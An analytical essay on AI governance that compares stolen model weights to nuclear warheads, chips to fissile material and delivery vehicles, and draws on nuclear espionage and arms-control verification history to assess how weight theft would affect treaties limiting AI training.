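If weights are a finished weapon, stealing them lets the thief skip production, the step that treaties can control best. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this comparison in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He asked readers to imagine that the Nazis had obtained an exact copy of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. In his view, an adversary could match trillions of dollars of spending and decades of work by stealing one file.

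In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) note that information about weapon design has often not been enough to produce a bomb, and conclude that someone with access to scientific information would not seriously undermine nuclear non-proliferation. They argue that published model weights are a bigger threat to controls on chips, with no obvious nuclear parallel, because a person with moderate skill in machine learning could use the model without the computing power needed to train it.

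Sastry and colleagues discuss weights that anyone can download. A state could do more with a stolen model than most individuals could, since it has more chips and engineers. But it would have good reason to keep its copy secret, so a theft would probably give far fewer people access to the model than a public release would.

Their account of the nuclear side is too reassuring. It fits bomb designs but not the centrifuge designs Khan stole, which helped Pakistan and later Iran end their shortage of fissile material. Stolen information therefore defeated material control long before anyone worried about AI models. The new problem with stolen AI weights is how little time other governments would have to respond. Pakistan had to build a plant and run it for years, and American intelligence knew about the plant by early 1979, well before it had produced enough uranium for a bomb. A state with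 stolen weights and a few suitable chips would not need to build anything comparable.

The comparison with a warhead also understates what the thief gains. A state can use a stolen warhead only once, but it can copy stolen weights to as many chips as it has and use them repeatedly.

The strongest objection to the view that stolen weights are a finished weapon is that a model does nothing until chips run it, whereas a warhead needs nothing more to do its full damage. Sixteen H100s could run one copy of a large model, enough for about 32 agents working on long tasks. That may be enough for a thief who wants to find one serious flaw in a rival's software. A state that wanted to replace a large research staff or run its cyber operations would still need a large supply of hardware. The view is therefore most convincing for tasks that need very little computation.

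### Chips as fissile material

Many proposals for AI treaties treat chips as equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the main reasons: both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium, since each depends on an input that is hard to make and that governments might be able to regulate. Inspectors could also detect and monitor both activities. The paper gives the example of a 960 MW data centre campus powered by a nuclear plant.

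If that is right, arms control should survive a theft wherever the power a state gains from a model depends on how many chips it has. The state can copy the stolen file for free, but it still has to obtain the chips. Barnett, who is generally pessimistic, accepts part of this argument. Developers can make some models more capable by running them for longer on each problem. He writes that if a model became dangerous only with a great deal of this extra computation, running it that way might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors were already monitoring.

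Inspectors did not keep nuclear espionage in check, so their record does not support this view. They had no right to enter the main sites in the Soviet Union and Pakistan, and comprehensive safeguards missed the secret programmes in Libya and Iran. According to Baker, Iraq and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under such safeguards without the IAEA noticing.

The same record shows what safeguards did well. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. A system for tracking chips would probably depend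 on intelligence agencies too.

Chips are also harder to track than fissile material in some respects. They are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might detect uranium. Enrichment plants release distinctive particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. But he notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, though that helps only with tracking new chips.

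The most serious objection is that a state with a stolen model can do something useful with only a handful of chips, and newer chips and better compression keep reducing the number. A bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, and better designs have reduced that amount only somewhat because physics limits how far it can fall. Inspectors could set a "significant quantity" of chips based on what a workforce of 30,000 agents needs, but that threshold would not stop a state from running one copy.

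During training, chips are like centrifuges because they make the product, in this case the weights. Once a state has the weights, its chips may be more like missiles, because they determine how much it can use the weights, much as missiles and bombers determine how many warheads a country can deliver. The United States and the Soviet Union already had the bomb when they began negotiating limits, so their treaties counted missiles and bombers instead of trying to keep either side from having warheads.

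Baker describes how verification worked under the three agreements with the most extensive checks: the INF Treaty, START I and New START. Each side declared where its missiles and other delivery vehicles were, and the other side checked with satellites and with inspections, which mostly involved counting and measuring. Across all three, he finds only one accusation of a serious secret violation. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile that the treaty banned.

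This record is encouraging for a limit on how many chips a state may use, rather than a ban on having a model. But a long-range missile is large, has one main purpose and usually needs test flights that others can see, whereas a chip running a stolen model looks like one running a lawful model. Inspectors under these treaties also visited only declared sites, and governments relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones.

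### Weights as know-how that goes out of date

A more sceptical view is that stolen weights resemble plans taken from a factory without its engineers. The thief can't easily produce the next model, and the stolen one soon falls behind. A 2021 report on nuclear espionage and its lessons for AI argues that a spy would find it very hard to pass on "research taste", the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Researchers learn it over years of working with more experienced colleagues and often can't fully explain it.

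Libya is the best nuclear evidence for this view. It had detailed papers but lacked the engineers and suppliers to use them. The Soviet Union also had papers, and it copied the American bomb without employing its designers, although its own physicists spent years checking the information. Pakistan got both the drawings and Khan, who had worked with them and brought home his list of suppliers. Stolen know-how therefore helped these states a great deal only when they had capable people of their own.

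Nuclear designs also stay useful for much longer than this view suggests AI models do. The Soviet Union's first bomb was a copy of a four-year-old design. The warhead plans that Libya received in about 2001 described a weapon from the 1960s, which would still have been dangerous if Libya could have built it. An old bomb can still destroy a city, even if a rival has a better one. A stolen AI model may likewise stay useful for some tasks, such as those that do not become harder over time. It would also become outdated more slowly if a treaty halted frontier training.

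The main weakness of the know-how comparison is that a person can run a model without understanding how it was trained. A centrifuge drawing shows engineers what to build, but they still need the skill to build it. A weights file already contains the results of training, so whoever obtains it mainly needs chips and people who can run the model.

A capable stolen model might also supply some of the expertise its new owners lack. It could help them write software or even improve their training methods, whereas a stolen centrifuge drawing could not help the Pakistanis solve their problems with uranium gas. A better model would leave its new owners less dependent on the people who built it.

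### Does spying matter less when scale matters more?

The 2021 report on nuclear espionage concluded that spies would matter less in AI if the "scaling hypothesis" were true, that is, if developers could eventually reach transformative AI by making current kinds of neural network large enough. The main obstacles would then be hardware and the willingness to pay for it, and there might be no secret comparable to the design of the plutonium bomb. If progress depended instead on a few abstract breakthroughs, a spy could easily pass them on and greatly help a rival.

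This reasoning is sound for stolen ideas, but stolen weights reverse it. Suppose that developing a model costs 100 units, divided between research and the computation for training. The figures are only an illustration:

| | Progress comes mainly from ideas | Progress comes mainly from scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 70 | 10 |
| Cost of training computation | 30 | 90 |
| Saved by stealing the ideas | 70 | 10 |
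| Saved by stealing the weights | 100 | 100 |

A rival that steals the ideas still has to pay for training. When progress comes mainly from scale, the rival saves only 10 units and has to pay the other 90. A rival that steals the weights avoids paying for either the ideas or the training, because the developer has already done the training. It still has to pay to run the model, as every user does.

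Stealing weights instead of ideas therefore saves the thief the cost of training, which in this example rises from 30 units to 90 as scale becomes more important. This is a problem for a treaty that works mainly by limiting training.

But the saving applies to only one model. If progress depends on scale, a state that lacks the chips to train the next model will have to steal again or fall behind. Stolen ideas could help with every later model, provided the state can afford to train them.

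Ideas can also reduce the computation that training requires. Barnett cites efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year, so a spy who delivered a full year of improvements would cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by between 67% and 98%. Even if scale matters most, stealing ideas could therefore save a rival more than the table suggests. The 2021 report partly allows for this, saying that spies might usefully pass on detailed engineering knowledge, including how to process data or assemble enough computing power. The rival would still need a training run, but a smaller one would be harder to find.

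The 2021 report suggests that restrictions on information and on physical materials might strengthen each other, because in the Soviet case stolen information about plutonium weakened the attempt to corner the supply of uranium ore. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) likewise proposes both controls on AI chips, modelled partly on those for fissile material, and better protection for research and weights. The case for combining the two is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, because a country that limited its rivals' chips but left its weights unprotected could have the models it trained on its own chips stolen.

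### Where Baker and Barnett part

Baker calls his conclusion "qualified optimism". He thinks that, with preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking large training runs would be no harder than problems governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. He uses examples to answer three likely objections.

Secrecy is one obstacle to inspections. Companies and governments may not want inspectors near their chips, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. In New START inspections, soft covers over the front ends of missiles let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their technical details.

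Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only AI development that needs a great deal of computation. This estimate excludes the cost of designing and making chips that can report what they have done, which he hopes further research could keep low.

The third is the lack of precedent. Nuclear inspections began with weak systems that governments later strengthened. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends that governments start with an incomplete system for AI that they can improve quickly, and that they develop secure ways to check chips without exposing private data. In 2026 Barnett was still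 urging governments to move chip monitoring beyond prototypes and demonstrations, so the work on checking chips is far from complete.

Baker reports several expert explanations for why early nuclear safeguards were so poor at finding secret sites, though he notes that the experts usually offer little evidence. One is that negotiators thought most states would find it too difficult to produce their own nuclear fuel. Khan's network made that assumption unsafe by selling the necessary designs and equipment. An AI treaty would repeat the mistake if it assumed that only states able to train a frontier model could use one.

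Although pessimistic, Barnett agrees with some of this. He also bases his plan on monitoring large groups of chips, and cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections. But he considers the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, so he wants governments to be able to stop anyone from training one.

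Baker and Barnett disagree because they assume different numbers of chips. Baker considers only AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and he is probably right that inspectors could learn to monitor it. Barnett asks what would happen if a dangerous model already existed and could run on a few chips. They could both be right, since they describe different situations. A state that steals a model skips the development Baker analyses and reaches the situation Barnett fears, unless it needs to run so many copies that it still requires thousands of chips.

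Even without a theft, Baker's assumption may not hold for long. If better methods reduced the computation needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would fit on 16 in about six years. At a factor of 60 each year, reaching 16 chips would take about 19 months. These estimates ignore memory limits and assume that the length of the run stays the same. A treaty that restricted research would slow the decline in computation needed.
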